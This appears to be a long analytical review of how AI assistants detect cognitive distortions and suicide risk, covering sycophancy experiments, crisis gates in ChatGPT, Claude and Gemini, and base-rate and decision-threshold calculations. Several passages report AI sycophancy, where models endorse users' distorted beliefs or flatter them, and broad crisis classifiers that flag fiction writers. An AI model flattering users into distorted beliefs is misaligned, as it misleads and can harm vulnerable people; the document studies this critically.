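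Training on well-written counselling replies could have produced much of that gain without any matching. A better test used the same trained model with different strategies. GPT-4o rated its guidance at 2.78 with the learned strategy, 2.34 with a random one and 2.27 with none. Matching therefore seems to improve the ratings, but the marking scheme favours it. On the guidance scale, open Socratic questions get 5 and replies that preach or use psychological terms get 2, so a reply that only announced "catastrophising" would probably do badly. On the scale for awareness of distortions, a warm reply that accepts the person's reasoning gets at most 3 out of 5, so these ratings could not have shown that listening alone was best.

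When risk is high, the system is supposed to stop discussing the person's thoughts and address their safety. In one example, a person writes that the pain has no end and that they have started to think about suicide. Experts labelled the message as catastrophising and emotional reasoning, but also high risk. The trained model asked whether the person was thinking of harming themselves now and directed them to a helpline or emergency room. If it had instead responded to the distortion by asking for evidence that the pain would last, it would have missed the emergency.

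This rule works only when the system detects the risk. The three trained versions missed 20%, 31% and 41% of high-risk cases. When the researchers removed the reward for safety, the version that had missed 31% missed 64%, even though GPT-4o, acting as judge, rated its strategies slightly higher (3.71, up from 3.55).

Nobody in distress received these replies. Ratings can show that a reply follows good CBT practice, but not whether a user would feel understood, think differently the next day or close the chat. According to the study, the system still needs clinical trials.

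### What happens when an assistant simply agrees

The case for responding to distortions would be stronger if leaving them alone harmed users. The main evidence on this comes from experiments on sycophancy, the tendency of AI models to agree with or flatter users too much.

In *Sycophantic AI Decreases Prosocial Intentions and Promotes Dependence*, Cheng, Lee and colleagues (2025) had 800 people discuss a real conflict from their own lives, over eight rounds of chat, with an AI model that either endorsed their actions or did not. Compared with the other group, people whose actions were endorsed rated themselves about one point more in the right on a seven-point scale and were half a point less willing to apologise or otherwise repair the relationship. They also trusted the model more and thought its replies were better. The version published in *Science*, Cheng, Lee and colleagues (2026),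 reports the same overall result from three experiments with 2,405 people.

The agreeable model mentioned the other person and their point of view less often, which suggests one way it could leave mind reading uncorrected. However, the experiment compared two kinds of reply, so the gap in how sure people were of themselves may have arisen because agreement raised their certainty, because the other model lowered it, or both.

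*Sycophantic AI increases attitude extremity and overconfidence* (Rathje, Ye and colleagues, 2025) reports three experiments with 3,285 participants in total. In the first, as Hedrih (2026) describes in *Sycophantic chatbots inflate people's perceptions that they are "better than average"*, 1,083 Americans talked to GPT-4o. Some discussed gun control with a version instructed to validate their views, some with a version instructed to question them, and some with the model without special instructions. A control group chatted about a neutral topic, owning cats and dogs. The later experiments added abortion, immigration and healthcare as topics, and used GPT-5, Claude and Gemini.

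Brief conversations with agreeable chatbots made people's attitudes more extreme and more certain, while chatbots that challenged them had the opposite effect. The third experiment tested the effects of facts and validation separately. One-sided facts accounted for most of the effect on attitudes, whereas validation mainly made the conversation more enjoyable. If that holds for personal problems, an assistant could sympathise with a user without entrenching a distorted thought, as long as it didn't supply arguments for the thought.

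Participants also considered the disagreeable chatbots highly biased and preferred the agreeable ones. A gate that challenges users might therefore change some people's minds but lead others to switch to a more flattering product.

Agreement from an AI doesn't always make people more extreme. Conlon and Schwardmann (2026), in *AI Sycophancy and Decisions*, gave 1,500 people AI advice across 30 decision settings. The advice was sycophantic, but it brought people who leaned in opposite directions closer together. The results suggest that users learned something from the advice and partly discounted the flattery. It is unknown whether distressed people would discount it in the same way.

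These experiments tested opinions, decisions and judgements of conflicts. None selected people for cognitive distortions or measured whether distorted thinking increased. A political opinion can be extreme without being distorted, and someone who overestimates how right they were in a conflict has a different problem from someone who thinks they ruin everything.

Flattery may contradict a distorted thought. Cheng and colleagues give the example of a user who says, "I think I did something wrong", and gets a model response insisting they did nothing wrong. For someone prone to personalisation, that response opposes the distortion, but it offers no evidence and may be false. The sycophancy experiments are more relevant to distortions about other people, where agreeing with the user usually means agreeing with the thought.

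*The Illusion of Agreement with ChatGPT* (Noshin and Sultana, 2026) quotes a Reddit post by a user who had told ChatGPT about a conflict with a colleague. ChatGPT endorsed every negative interpretation. The user later decided that they had been reading too much into things, and that following the advice would have escalated an imaginary conflict. This is one person's account, but it is closer to unchallenged mind reading than anything in the experiments.

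Harm could also build up slowly. In *Sycophantic AI Makes Human Interaction Feel More Effortful and Less Satisfying Over Time*, Ibrahim, Hafner and colleagues ran five studies with 3,075 people, one of which lasted three weeks. The agreeable AI gave people emotional support straight away, but over time their interactions with other people felt harder and less rewarding. That is a reason to avoid constant agreement, but an assistant can do that without detecting distortions.

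### The missing comparison

A brief search of PubMed and a large preprint server found no trial that compared naming a distortion, asking a question about the thought, listening with empathy, and leaving the reply unchanged.

The closest trial tested a chatbot that helped people reinterpret a breakup. Menzel, Schimpf and Bohné (2026), in *Can AI Help You Get Over Your Breakup?*, randomly assigned 254 adults either to a survey followed by one chat or to the survey alone. The chat reduced distress compared with the survey alone, and a smaller advantage seemed to persist a month later.

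This is stronger evidence of benefit than Sharma's before-and-after figures because it includes a comparison with an untreated group. But people may have felt better because they told the story to something that responded, or because they expected to feel better, rather than because they reinterpreted the breakup. A group that talked to a sympathetic chatbot that didn't help them reinterpret the breakup would have helped to separate these explanations.

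Other research also leaves open whether responding to a distortion helps the user. *The Effectiveness of AI Chatbots in Alleviating Mental Distress*, a meta-analysis of trials with adolescents and young adults, found that chatbots reduced negative thoughts about oneself and one's appearance by a quarter of a standard deviation. The comparison groups were passive, so the result doesn't show which kind of reply helped. In *Using a conversational agent for thought recording as a cognitive therapy task*, Burger, Neerincx and Brinkman (2022) tested whether automated feedback on what 308 people wrote about their thoughts made them more motivated to keep recording, but didn't test whether it made them feel better.

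Without a direct comparison, the best argument for asking about a suspected distortion instead of naming it is that asking does less damage when the assistant is wrong. If a user's manager really was unimpressed, "What makes you think he was unimpressed?" is still a reasonable question, but "That's mind reading" would be false.

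## What deployed assistants detect and what happens next

ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini already have detectors for crisis signals and other signs of acute distress. None of the companies' announcements lists cognitive distortions among the triggers. The announcements describe in some detail what happens after a detector is triggered, but they don't report how often the detectors are wrong.

| Assistant | Signal | Gate action |
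|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT | Acute distress | Switch to another model |
| ChatGPT | Earlier signs of suicide risk, self-harm or harm to others | A note in the model's input, which should make its reply more cautious |
| ChatGPT | A serious self-harm concern, confirmed by a human reviewer | An alert to someone the user has nominated |
| Claude | Suicidal thoughts or self-harm, including in fiction or about someone else | A banner with helplines and a safety-plan tool |
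| Gemini | A possible need for mental health information | A "Help is available" panel |
| Gemini | A possible suicide or self-harm crisis | One-touch access to a hotline for the rest of the conversation |

### ChatGPT

OpenAI's *Strengthening ChatGPT’s responses in sensitive conversations* (2025) estimates how often three kinds of signal appear.

| Signal | Share of weekly users | Share of messages |
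|---|---|---|
| Possible psychosis or mania | 0.07% | 0.01% |
| Possible suicide risk | 0.15% | 0.05% |
| Possible heightened emotional attachment to ChatGPT | 0.15% | 0.03% |

The suicide-risk figure for users covers only explicit signs of planning or intent, while the figure for messages also includes implicit signs and suicidal thoughts without a plan. NPR's *She told no one about her agony except ChatGPT* (2026) calculates that 0.15% of users would be more than 1.35 million people a week if ChatGPT has 900 million users.

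OpenAI warns that these estimates may change materially, because small differences in measurement have a large effect when the signal is so rare. It adds in a footnote that it has to accept some false positives to get useful recall. It reports neither precision nor recall, so outsiders can't tell how many of the flagged users were at risk or how many at-risk users the system missed.

Psychiatrists and psychologists also rated more than 1,800 ChatGPT replies, and agreed 71% to 77% of the time on whether a reply was desirable. This figure measures agreement about how the assistant should respond, not about whether the user was in danger, and it appears to be raw agreement, uncorrected for chance. If each clinician approved half the replies, chance alone would produce 50% agreement, and kappa would be between 0.42 and 0.54. If each approved 80%, chance agreement would be 68%, and kappa only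 0.09 to 0.28. Experts therefore disagree fairly often about what an assistant should say, even in conversations already identified as serious.

The same clinicians found 39% to 52% fewer undesirable replies from an updated GPT-5 than from GPT-4o. In automated tests on suicide and self-harm, the share of acceptable replies rose from 77% to 91% between two versions of GPT-5. OpenAI's *Addendum to GPT-5 System Card* (2025) explains that language models graded tests like these, and that the company built its newer tests around cases its models were handling badly. The failure rates are therefore higher than in ordinary use. They also don't measure how often a model fails to recognise a crisis, because a model can recognise one and still reply badly.

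OpenAI has changed which model handles ChatGPT conversations that show acute distress. It first planned to use a reasoning model, which works through a problem before answering, whichever model the user had chosen. Willison (2025) quotes Nick Turley, the head of ChatGPT, as saying that the system switches models one message at a time and that ChatGPT will tell users which model is active if they ask. By October 2025, OpenAI was sending some of these conversations to GPT-5 Instant instead, to give users a helpful reply more quickly.

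OpenAI's *Helping ChatGPT better recognize context in sensitive conversations* (2026) describes a newer system that uses information from more than one conversation. It relies on "safety summaries", short notes about earlier signs of risk that the company keeps for a limited time. A request that looks harmless alone may look different if the user talked about suicide two days before. In OpenAI's tests, safe replies in suicide and self-harm cases improved by 50% within long conversations and by 39% across separate ones. OpenAI doesn't give the starting rates, so the first figure could mean a rise from 40% to 60% or from 60% to 90%. The summaries scored 4.93 out of 5 for relevance but 4.34 for factual accuracy. An inaccurate note could affect replies in several later conversations, whereas a false flag on one message might affect only one.

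### Trusted Contact

ChatGPT's most intrusive gate action for adults is an alert to another person. OpenAI's *Introducing Trusted Contact in ChatGPT* (2026) sets out the steps:

1. The user nominates an adult, who has a week to accept.
2. If an automated system later detects a serious self-harm concern, ChatGPT warns the user that it may notify the contact. It also suggests ways for the user to start that conversation.
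3. Trained reviewers look at the situation. OpenAI aims to finish this within an hour.
4. If the reviewers share the concern, the contact receives a short message saying that self-harm came up and encouraging them to check in. It contains no quotations from the chat.

Human review should remove some false alarms before they reach a friend or relative, but it can't catch cases the automated system never flagged. OpenAI acknowledges that an alert may not reflect exactly what the user is going through. It doesn't say how often reviewers reject a flag, which would give a first measure of the detector's precision.

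ChatGPT's Trusted Contact feature can only help people who have set it up. NPR's *ChatGPT has a feature to help those in crisis* (2026) reports that OpenAI described adoption as "good" without giving numbers. A producer who opened a new account for the story saw no mention of the feature. When she asked about it in voice mode, ChatGPT at first suggested she was thinking of another app.

### Claude and Gemini

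Claude's banner comes from a separate classifier that scans conversations as they happen. The classifier is deliberately broad. A published protocol from Anthropic includes users who want advice about helping someone else, as well as fiction that centres on suicide or self-harm, so someone writing a novel about a bereaved family could see the banner even when the classifier is working as designed. In *Crisis Helpline Support in Claude*, Anthropic tells users that it would rather offer unneeded help than miss someone who could use it. Dismissing the banner hides it for about two hours.

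This preference is easier to defend for a banner than for an alert to a relative. Showing the novelist a banner is correct under Anthropic's rules, even though it reflects a wrong judgement about the novelist's state of mind.

In December 2025, Anthropic published results for Claude's replies but not for the classifier. Its three newest models at the time responded appropriately to between 98.6% and 99.3% of single messages with clear risk. In longer conversations, Claude Opus 4.5 responded appropriately in 86% of scenarios and Sonnet 4.5 in 78%. These tests left out the standing instructions that Claude receives on Claude.ai, so it may do better there than it did in the tests. Anthropic later found that Mythos 5 and Fable 5 had got worse in some conversations about suicide and self-harm, and dealt with most of the problem by updating those instructions.

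*An update on our mental health work* (Jones Bell and Richardson, 2026) describes how Google's Gemini separates general mental health concerns from emergencies. Gemini shows an information panel when someone may need mental health information. Once it recognises a possible suicide or self-harm crisis, it keeps an option on screen to call, text or chat with a hotline directly. The announcement gives no error rates for either case.

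### How distortions come in

These assistants come closest to acting on a distortion through how the companies train them to answer. Jones Bell and Richardson write in the announcement that Gemini should avoid reinforcing false beliefs and gently distinguish subjective experience from objective fact. That could apply to a user who is sure a colleague despises them, though they present it as part of the work on acute mental health situations. OpenAI has a similar rule against affirming ungrounded beliefs, but its example is a delusion, in which a user thinks aircraft are stealing their thoughts.

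CBT chatbots such as Woebot do help users question distorted thoughts, but their users have chosen that exercise.

Anthropic had its models continue older conversations in which Claude may have been sycophantic. Opus 4.5 corrected course 10% of the time and Haiku 4.5 37% of the time. Anthropic had trained Haiku to push back more, and found that this sometimes felt excessive to users. If a gate made an assistant question distorted thoughts, the right amount of disagreement would be similarly hard to set.

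### When the assistant distorts the picture

Anthropic has also studied whether Claude's replies could leave users with false beliefs. *Who's in Charge?* (Sharma, McCain and colleagues, 2026) analysed 1.5 million conversations on Claude.ai from 12 to 19 December 2025 for three kinds of "disempowerment potential": the conversation might distort the user's beliefs about reality, replace their moral judgements with Claude's, or lead them to hand over personal decisions.

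Claude Haiku 4.5 first removed conversations with little relevance, such as purely technical ones. Claude Opus 4.5 rated the rest from "none" to "severe" and summarised the behaviour it found. Software then grouped similar summaries so the researchers could study common patterns without reading private chats.

Severe potential for reality distortion appeared in 0.076% of conversations, or about one in 1,300. The other two kinds were rarer. About one conversation in 300 showed a severely vulnerable user, such as someone in an acute crisis. Moderate or severe potential of any kind appeared in about 8% of conversations about relationships and lifestyle, but less than 1% of those about software development.

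These rates measure potential harm, because a transcript seldom shows what the user went on to believe. In 0.048% of conversations, the user showed signs of having adopted a distorted belief, sometimes followed by actions such as ending a relationship. The true rate is probably higher, since people may act on a belief without returning to tell Claude.

The researchers found that over 95% of Opus's ratings were within one level of human ratings. That is a lenient standard on a four-level scale, because a program that rated every conversation "mild" would meet it for all but the severe cases. The first filter also screened out about a tenth of the conversations with moderate or severe signs, so the published rates may be slightly low.

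Reality distortion most often occurred through sycophantic validation, in which Claude endorsed what the user already believed. The next most common form was false precision, in which Claude made exact claims about things nobody could know. Outright invention was rare. The beliefs were most often about what other people were thinking, which is also the subject of the cognitive distortion called mind reading. Most users sought confirmation and built on it when they got it, and few tested the belief against other evidence. These findings come from 7,200 conversations with moderate or severe potential for reality distortion. Opus coded summaries of groups of these conversations, so the proportions are rough.

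Anthropic's classifiers rate the whole interaction, while a distortion detector checks only what the user writes. If someone writes, "My sister hasn't called. She must hate me," a distortion detector should flag the message before the assistant answers. Anthropic's reality-distortion rating depends on the answer. "Yes, she clearly resents you" would count against Claude, but "Has something happened between you?" would not.

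This suggests a different kind of gate, which checks the assistant's draft for unwarranted agreement. It would only need to check whether the conversation supports the draft, not whether the user's thinking is distorted. But it wouldn't help a user whose thoughts are getting darker while the assistant answers sensibly.

User ratings are a poor way to judge whether such a gate works. In a separate set of rated conversations, users gave more approval than average to those with moderate or severe disempowerment potential. This is consistent with the sycophancy experiments, in which people preferred agreeable chatbots.

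### Is detection or response the weaker step?

*AI Chatbots Often Fail To Help Users in Mental-Health Crisis* (Nix, TIME, October 2026) reported that chatbots were good at spotting distress but frequently failed to refer users to help. The research it covers appears to be *DistressBench* (2026), a set of 718 conversations about suicide and self-harm written by licensed clinicians and crisis counsellors. For each conversation, clinicians specified what a model should recognise and what it should then do, such as name a particular crisis service.

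The test covered 25 leading models. When a model met every criterion for recognising the crisis, it still left out at least one required action 35.3% of the time. The best model did so 15.9% of the time. Voss (2026), in *35% of AI Chatbots Fail Mental Crisis Interventions*, attributes the work to Scale AI and says that in the 35% of conversations, models recognised a suicidal user but gave no hotline. This overstates the failure, because most of the incomplete replies still offered some route to help. For example, a reply could fail by giving a general helpline when the clinicians had asked for a more suitable one.

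Models also scored lower on multi-turn conversations (68.5%) than on single messages (74.2%). The researchers don't offer a reason, because clinicians could not label individual turns reliably enough.

Detection is harder when the signs are indirect. Axios' *AI chatbots struggle with subtle mental health cues* (2026) describes tests by the Seattle company Mpathic, in which 50 clinicians designed 300 suicide-related role plays of 10 to 15 turns. Six major models mostly avoided dangerous answers but struggled when the risk was subtle or emerged slowly. People in distress may give clearer signs than these role plays do, or none at all.

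*Beyond Simulations* (Stamatis, Meyerhoff and colleagues, 2026) examined 20,000 real conversations from Ash, an app made for mental health support. Several of the researchers work for Ash's maker, Slingshot AI. The app's conversational model learned to recognise risk and offer crisis resources, while a separate classifier reads users' messages and can trigger a banner.

The researchers had a language model check each conversation four times for signs of suicidal thoughts or self-harm. Psychologists reviewed the conversations that the model flagged but Ash's classifier had missed. In September, one flag in four runs was enough to trigger a review, but this produced too many false alarms for the psychologists to handle, so in December the researchers required three.

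| | September 2025 | December 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Conversations | 10,000 | 10,000 |
| Flagged by the judge | 576 | 224 |
| Also caught by Ash's classifier | 300 | 156 |
| Reviewed by psychologists | 276 | 68 |
| Confirmed as suicidal thoughts or self-harm | 45 | 35 |
| Confirmed, and Ash's model gave crisis resources | 42 | 35 |

Ash's classifier missed 80 confirmed cases, and its conversational model gave crisis resources in 77 of them. The classifier caught at most 85% of the genuine cases among those the judge flagged (456 of 536), assuming all 456 conversations it caught were genuine. In one conversation, a user explained a private code that used shapes and colours for self-harm and levels of risk. When the user later wrote only in code, the classifier did not flag it, but the model recognised the meaning and offered help. This supports letting an assistant use the whole conversation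 instead of relying on a separate detector alone.

The paper's headline failure rate of 0.38% is three failures out of all 800 conversations that the judge flagged, many of which contained no risk. The rate among the 80 confirmed cases that the classifier missed is 3.8%, which better describes how often the second layer failed after the first had. All three failures involved self-harm without suicidal intent. In one, Ash gave no helpline, but the user said in feedback that the urge to cut had gone away after they talked. Counting helplines is a convenient way to score replies, but it doesn't measure whether a reply helped.

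Psychologists also reviewed 600 randomly chosen conversations to look for cases the judge had missed. They found six with suicidal thoughts or self-harm. The judge had flagged all six, along with five others, so its positive predictive value was 54.5%. Ash gave crisis resources every time.

Stamatis and colleagues conclude, with 95% confidence, that the whole system fails in at most 0.5% of conversations. But only 1% of the sampled conversations contained a genuine case, so a failure rate of 0.5% would mean the system missed half of them. Six cases are too few to rule that out. The result also may not carry over to ChatGPT or Claude, because the users had opened an app for mental health support and agreed to share their data.

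The tests suggest that assistants are worse at responding than at detecting when someone states a crisis plainly, and worse at detecting when someone only hints at it. A distortion detector could help only with detection. It would not make a model mention the crisis service it had left out, and no test here shows that it would find the indirect cases.

A complete reply may not be enough either. NPR reports that Sophie Rottenberg, 29, confided in ChatGPT for months before she died by suicide in February 2025. ChatGPT had recommended the US crisis line 988, but it is unclear whether she contacted it, and her therapist did not know she was suicidal. Holly Wilcox, who directs a suicide prevention centre at Johns Hopkins University, told NPR that people who intend to die need to connect with a trained person. Voss reports that, according to Kelly Zuromski of the nonprofit Crisis Text Line, it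 is uncertain who follows through on a referral.

### What the law requires

Some US states require crisis protocols for companion chatbots, which people use for social or emotional contact. California's SB 243 of 2025 requires operators to have a protocol for suicidal thoughts and self-harm, refer users who express them to a crisis service, and publish the details. From July 2027, operators must also report their number of referrals each year, but this count won't include people the detector missed. New York's law on AI companions requires operators to make reasonable efforts to detect suicidal thoughts or self-harm, and to refer users who express them to a crisis service.

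Illinois's 2025 Wellness and Oversight for Psychological Resources Act prohibits licensed therapists from letting AI detect a client's emotions or mental states, or talk to the client in the therapist's place. It is debatable whether a program that labels distorted thoughts detects a "mental state", so a therapist in Illinois would have good reason to ask a lawyer before using one.

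## What error rates would mean across many conversations

A detector on a popular assistant would check millions of conversations, so even a low error rate would produce many false flags. Whether these outnumber the correct flags depends on how common the target is. Distortions are common in some groups, but crises are rare almost everywhere. If a detector that is reliable for distortions were equally accurate at spotting crises, nearly all of its crisis flags could still be wrong.

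### From error rates to predictive value

Sensitivity, or recall, is the share of true cases that a detector flags. Specificity is the share of other cases that it does not flag. For example, a detector with a sensitivity of 80% and a specificity of 95% would miss one in five true cases and raise a false alarm in one in 20 other cases.

Write s for sensitivity, c for specificity and p for the base rate. True cases that the detector flags make up s × p of the total, and false alarms make up (1 − c) × (1 − p). The positive predictive value (PPV), another name for precision, is then

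PPV = s × p ÷ (s × p + (1 − c) × (1 − p)).

About 24% of the patients' messages in *Automated Detection of Cognitive Distortions in Text Exchanges* contained a distortion. At that base rate,

PPV = 0.8 × 0.24 ÷ (0.8 × 0.24 + 0.05 × 0.76) = 0.192 ÷ 0.230 = 0.83.

OpenAI estimates that 0.15% of weekly ChatGPT users show explicit signs of suicidal planning or intent, which gives a rough base rate for crises. If the same share of conversations were crises, a million conversations would contain 1,500. The detector would catch 1,200 of them but would also flag 49,925 (5%) of the other 998,500, so only 2.3% of its flags would be correct.

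| Base rate | Right flags per million | Wrong flags per million | PPV |
|---|---|---|---|
| 24% (distortions in patients' messages) | 192,000 | 38,000 | 83% |
| 1% | 8,000 | 49,500 | 14% |
| 0.15% (crises) | 1,200 | 49,925 | 2.3% |
| 0.05% | 400 | 49,975 | 0.8% |

The true share of conversations may well be below 0.15%, since a user in crisis may also ask about other things that week. OpenAI compares the problem to testing for a disease that affects one person in 10,000. If the test had 99% sensitivity and specificity, only about 1% of people who tested positive would have the disease.

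A test set can hide how often a detector's flags would be wrong in real use if it contains too high a share of crises. If half its conversations are crises, 94% of the illustrative detector's flags will be right. Spittal, Guo and colleagues (2025) make this criticism of studies that compare equal numbers of people who did and did not harm themselves, in *Machine learning algorithms and their predictive accuracy for suicide and self-harm*.

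The language model judge in the Ash audit by Stamatis and colleagues had a specificity of 99.2%, far better than the illustrative 95%. At the audit's base rate of 1%, just over half of its flags were right. At a base rate of 0.15%, only about 15% would be right, even if the judge never missed a case. Because the sample was small, that share could be anywhere from 7% to 33% within the confidence interval for specificity.

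*Evaluating Deception, Not Just Deepfakes* (2026) gives an example of how accurate a defence must be when attacks are rare. A defence that stops 90% of attacks and wrongly interrupts 1% of harmless interactions has a precision of 47.6% when 1% of interactions are attacks. If attacks are ten times rarer, it must wrongly interrupt only 0.1% of harmless interactions to be about as precise. Since developers rarely know the base rate exactly, the paper recommends reporting precision for a range of plausible values.

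### Distortions as evidence of danger

The 2.3% figure is for a detector that looks for crises directly. A distortion detector could reach 83% at detecting distortions and still do much worse than 2.3% at finding people in danger.

This is easier to calculate with odds. A base rate of 0.15% is odds of 1 to 666. A flag multiplies the odds by the likelihood ratio, which is sensitivity ÷ (1 − specificity). For the illustrative detector, this ratio is 0.80 ÷ 0.05 = 16, which gives odds of about 1 to 42, or 2.3% again. *The 'double whammy' of low prevalence in clinical risk prediction* (Fanshawe and Fazel, 2021) reports that raising a risk of 1% to 10%, 25% or 50% takes likelihood ratios of 11, 33 and 99, respectively. Raising a risk of 0.15% to 50% would take a likelihood ratio of 666.

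Based on the averages in the helpline study by ten Thij and colleagues, one marker match has a likelihood ratio of 0.228 ÷ 0.192, or 1.19, which would raise a risk of 0.15% to about 0.18%. This calculation uses people who contacted the helpline to represent those at risk and Twitter users to represent everyone else. Ten matching messages in a row would raise the risk to 0.83% if each were independent evidence, but they wouldn't be, because someone who often says "never" will keep matching for the same reason.

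A better distortion detector might not help much, because its usefulness is limited by how often people who are not in danger think in distorted ways. Suppose that half of all messages from people in crisis contain a distortion, and 24% of everyone else's do. A detector that identified distortions perfectly would have a likelihood ratio of 0.50 ÷ 0.24, or about 2, and only 0.3% of the messages it flagged would come from people in crisis. If just 5% of other people's messages were distorted, the ratio would be 10 and the share would be 1.5%.

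Models that predict suicide and self-harm have similar trouble, even with access to medical records. Spittal and colleagues pooled 53 studies and found likelihood ratios between 6.5 and 9.9. At a ratio of 10, 0.1% of the people labelled high-risk in the general population would die by suicide within a year. Among people who had just left hospital after harming themselves, 66% of those labelled high-risk would harm themselves again.

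The share of correct flags also depends on the time window. *Predicting suicide death among veterans after psychiatric hospitalization using transformer based models* examined the 5% of patients whom a model rated most at risk. Of these, 0.19% died by suicide within seven days of discharge, compared with 1.6% within 180 days. Forecasting later events is harder than recognising a crisis someone has just described, but a distortion detector meant to give early warning would have to do it.

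### Errors over a long conversation

A detector that checks every message has many chances to be wrong. With a false alarm rate of 5% per message and independent errors, the chance of at least one false alarm in 40 messages is

1 − 0.95⁴⁰ = 0.87.

The chance of at least one error is 40% after ten messages. To keep that chance to 5% over 40 messages, the error rate per message would have to be about 0.13%.

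Repeated checks also catch more true cases. If a user in crisis sends three messages that show it, the detector has a 99% chance of flagging at least one of them. But when 87% of harmless 40-message conversations also produce a flag, at least one flag in a conversation is very weak evidence of a crisis and would raise the estimated risk only from 0.15% to 0.17%.

If a developer required five flags in 40 messages before acting, only about 5% of harmless conversations would reach that threshold. But the system would miss about nine in ten users who mentioned suicide once and then changed the subject.

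All these figures assume that errors on different messages are independent. In practice, the cause of a false alarm, such as a user's favourite phrase or a novel they are writing, often persists from one message to the next. In the most extreme case, the detector would wrongly flag all 40 messages in 5% of harmless conversations and none in the rest. The average would still be two false alarms per conversation.

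Real detectors fall between these extremes. As errors concentrate in the same people, fewer people receive false alarms, but each of them receives more. Requiring five flags also becomes less effective, because one habit of speech can produce all five.

### When a flag justifies acting

Whether a PPV of 2.3% is good enough depends on what the assistant does with the flag. Rousson and Zumbrunn (2011), in *Decision curve analysis revisited*, derive a threshold for medical treatment that works equally well for a gate. Let p now be the probability that a flagged user is in crisis. Acting brings a benefit if the user is in crisis and does harm if not, so it is worthwhile on average when

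p × benefit > (1 − p) × harm.

Rearranging gives the action threshold, the lowest probability at which acting does more good than harm:

t = harm ÷ (harm + benefit).

Suppose a helpline number under a reply helps a user in crisis 99 times as much as it harms a user who doesn't need it. Showing it then does more good than harm on average when the chance of a crisis is above a threshold of 1 ÷ (1 + 99), or 1%. Alerting a relative might help a user in crisis more, but a mistaken alert could do far more harm by exposing a private conversation or starting a family quarrel. If the benefit were only 19 times the harm, the threshold would be 5%. These ratios are assumptions, and choosing them means judging how many needless alerts are acceptable for each useful one.

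Net benefit applies the threshold to a whole set of conversations. It counts the right flags and subtracts the wrong ones, weighted by how much harm each does relative to the benefit of a right one:

net benefit = TP/n − (FP/n) × t/(1 − t),

where TP is the number of right flags, FP the number of wrong flags and n the number of conversations. In the crisis example,

- at t = 1%, net benefit = 0.0012 − 0.049925 × 1/99 = +0.0007;
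- at t = 5%, net benefit = 0.0012 − 0.049925 × 1/19 = −0.0014.

The first result is equivalent to about 700 correct flags per million conversations with no false ones. The second means the gate does more harm than good. The same detector could therefore be good enough for an unobtrusive line about a helpline but not for an alert to a relative. Net benefit is zero when the threshold t equals the PPV, so a gate with this detector is worth having only if t is below 2.3%.

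*A simple, step-by-step guide to interpreting decision curve analysis* (Vickers, van Calster and Steyerberg, 2019) recommends also comparing a test with acting on everyone and with acting on no one. At t = 1%, showing the helpline line in every conversation would be worse than showing it in none. But showing it to everyone would also reach the 300 people the detector misses, so it would be better than using the detector if the harm from an unneeded line were less than about 1/3,000 of the benefit from a needed one. A permanent helpline link in a menu may do that little harm.

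The threshold also depends on how often the action works. Suppose the ratio of 99 assumed that everyone in crisis who saw the helpline number would call it, but only one in ten does. The benefit is then a tenth as large, the threshold rises to about 9%, and a flag from the detector no longer justifies even showing the number.

Psychiatrists disagree about what low predictive values mean for suicide prediction. In *Pokorny's complaint*, Nielssen, Wallace and Large (2017) cite a 1983 study in which 96.3% of high-risk predictions were wrong and more than half of the suicides were in the low-risk group. They argue for offering every patient an adequate standard of care rather than using predictions to decide who gets treatment. Spittal and colleagues also reject using predictions this way.

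In *Suicide risk assessment tools and prediction models*, Seyedsalehi and Fazel (2024) reply to earlier critics that whether a predictive value is too low depends on what action follows. A low value may be acceptable if the action is harmless and has other benefits. Fazel helped develop one of these tools, but the argument follows from the threshold formula.

In *Accuracy Requirements for Cost-effective Suicide Risk Prediction Among Primary Care Patients*, Ross, Zuromski and colleagues modelled what happens when a doctor first evaluates every flagged patient in person. A course of follow-up phone calls would be cost-effective if at least 0.8% of flagged patients would otherwise attempt suicide within a year. For CBT, which costs about 11 times as much per patient, the threshold was 1.7%. An assistant's 2.3% isn't directly comparable, because it refers to current crises, not future attempts.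 The model also measured costs in money and patients' time, whereas the main harm of a needless alert to a relative might be lost trust.

The critics' case is strongest when treatment is scarce, because a wrong prediction can then deprive someone else of care. An assistant that shows one person a helpline number doesn't keep it from anyone else, so the main questions are whether the message annoys people and whether anyone uses the number.

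### Combining signals or asking first

A developer could add a second detector. The table shows the effect in a million conversations with 1,500 crises, if both detectors had a sensitivity of 80% and a specificity of 95%. Their errors are independent except in the fourth row. In the last row, a single check for a distortion marker replaces the second detector, using the helpline figures.

| The gate acts when | Right flags | Wrong flags | Missed crises | PPV |
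|---|---|---|---|---|
| One crisis detector fires | 1,200 | 49,925 | 300 | 2.3% |
| Either of two fires | 1,440 | 97,354 | 60 | 1.5% |
| Both fire | 960 | 2,496 | 540 | 28% |
| Both fire, but the second repeats half of the first's false alarms | 960 | 24,963 | 540 | 3.7% |
| One fires and the message has a distortion marker | 274 | 9,586 | 1,226 | 2.8% |

Requiring both detectors to fire helps a great deal if they make different mistakes, but two models trained on the same labelled conversations would probably share many mistakes, which would make the requirement much less useful. The distortion marker is a poor second signal because requiring it would discard more than three quarters of the correct flags and barely raise the PPV.

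Combining detectors can also increase false alarms. *Fusion Under Component Failure* (2026) tested detectors of AI-generated images and found that a combined system had 9.4 times the false alarm rate of one of its components. If 1% of images were AI-generated, 13% of the combined system's flags would be correct, compared with 57% of the component's.

An assistant can also check a flag by asking the user. Suppose it gently asks how the person is and whether they are safe after each of the 51,125 flags from the single crisis detector. If 80% of those in crisis confirm it, and 2% of the others give an answer that looks like confirmation, 960 correct flags and about 1,000 false ones remain. The PPV rises from 2.3% to 49%, so alerting a relative, which has a threshold of 5%, would now have a positive net benefit.

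The assistant would have to put the question to nearly 50,000 people who were not in crisis, so it is worth asking only if it does more than about 42 times as much good for someone in crisis as it does harm to someone who is not. Of the people in crisis, 240 would not confirm it, in addition to the 300 the detector had missed. The answer rates are also guesses. If 10% of the people not in crisis seemed to confirm one, perhaps because they were joking or writing in character, alerts would still pass the 5% threshold, but about five in six would go to relatives of people who were not in crisis.

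## Misclassification, paternalism and users' own accounts

Two letters from the Therapist Q&A dataset, both used in *Towards Consistent Detection of Cognitive Distortions*, show how a wrong label could harm someone if an assistant acted on it. Nobody has verified where the dataset's letters came from, but people do bring similar problems to assistants.

### Two letters and their labels

In the first letter, a young woman in Bangladesh describes four years in a physically and mentally abusive marriage. She has tried to satisfy her husband and his family, but she is always being told that she is good for nothing and should probably kill herself. She has repeatedly been falsely accused of infidelity, and recently she "just couldn't tolerate all that anymore". Human annotators labelled the letter as overgeneralisation. *Towards Consistent Detection of Cognitive Distortions* reports that GPT-4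 labelled it as emotional reasoning and all-or-nothing thinking.

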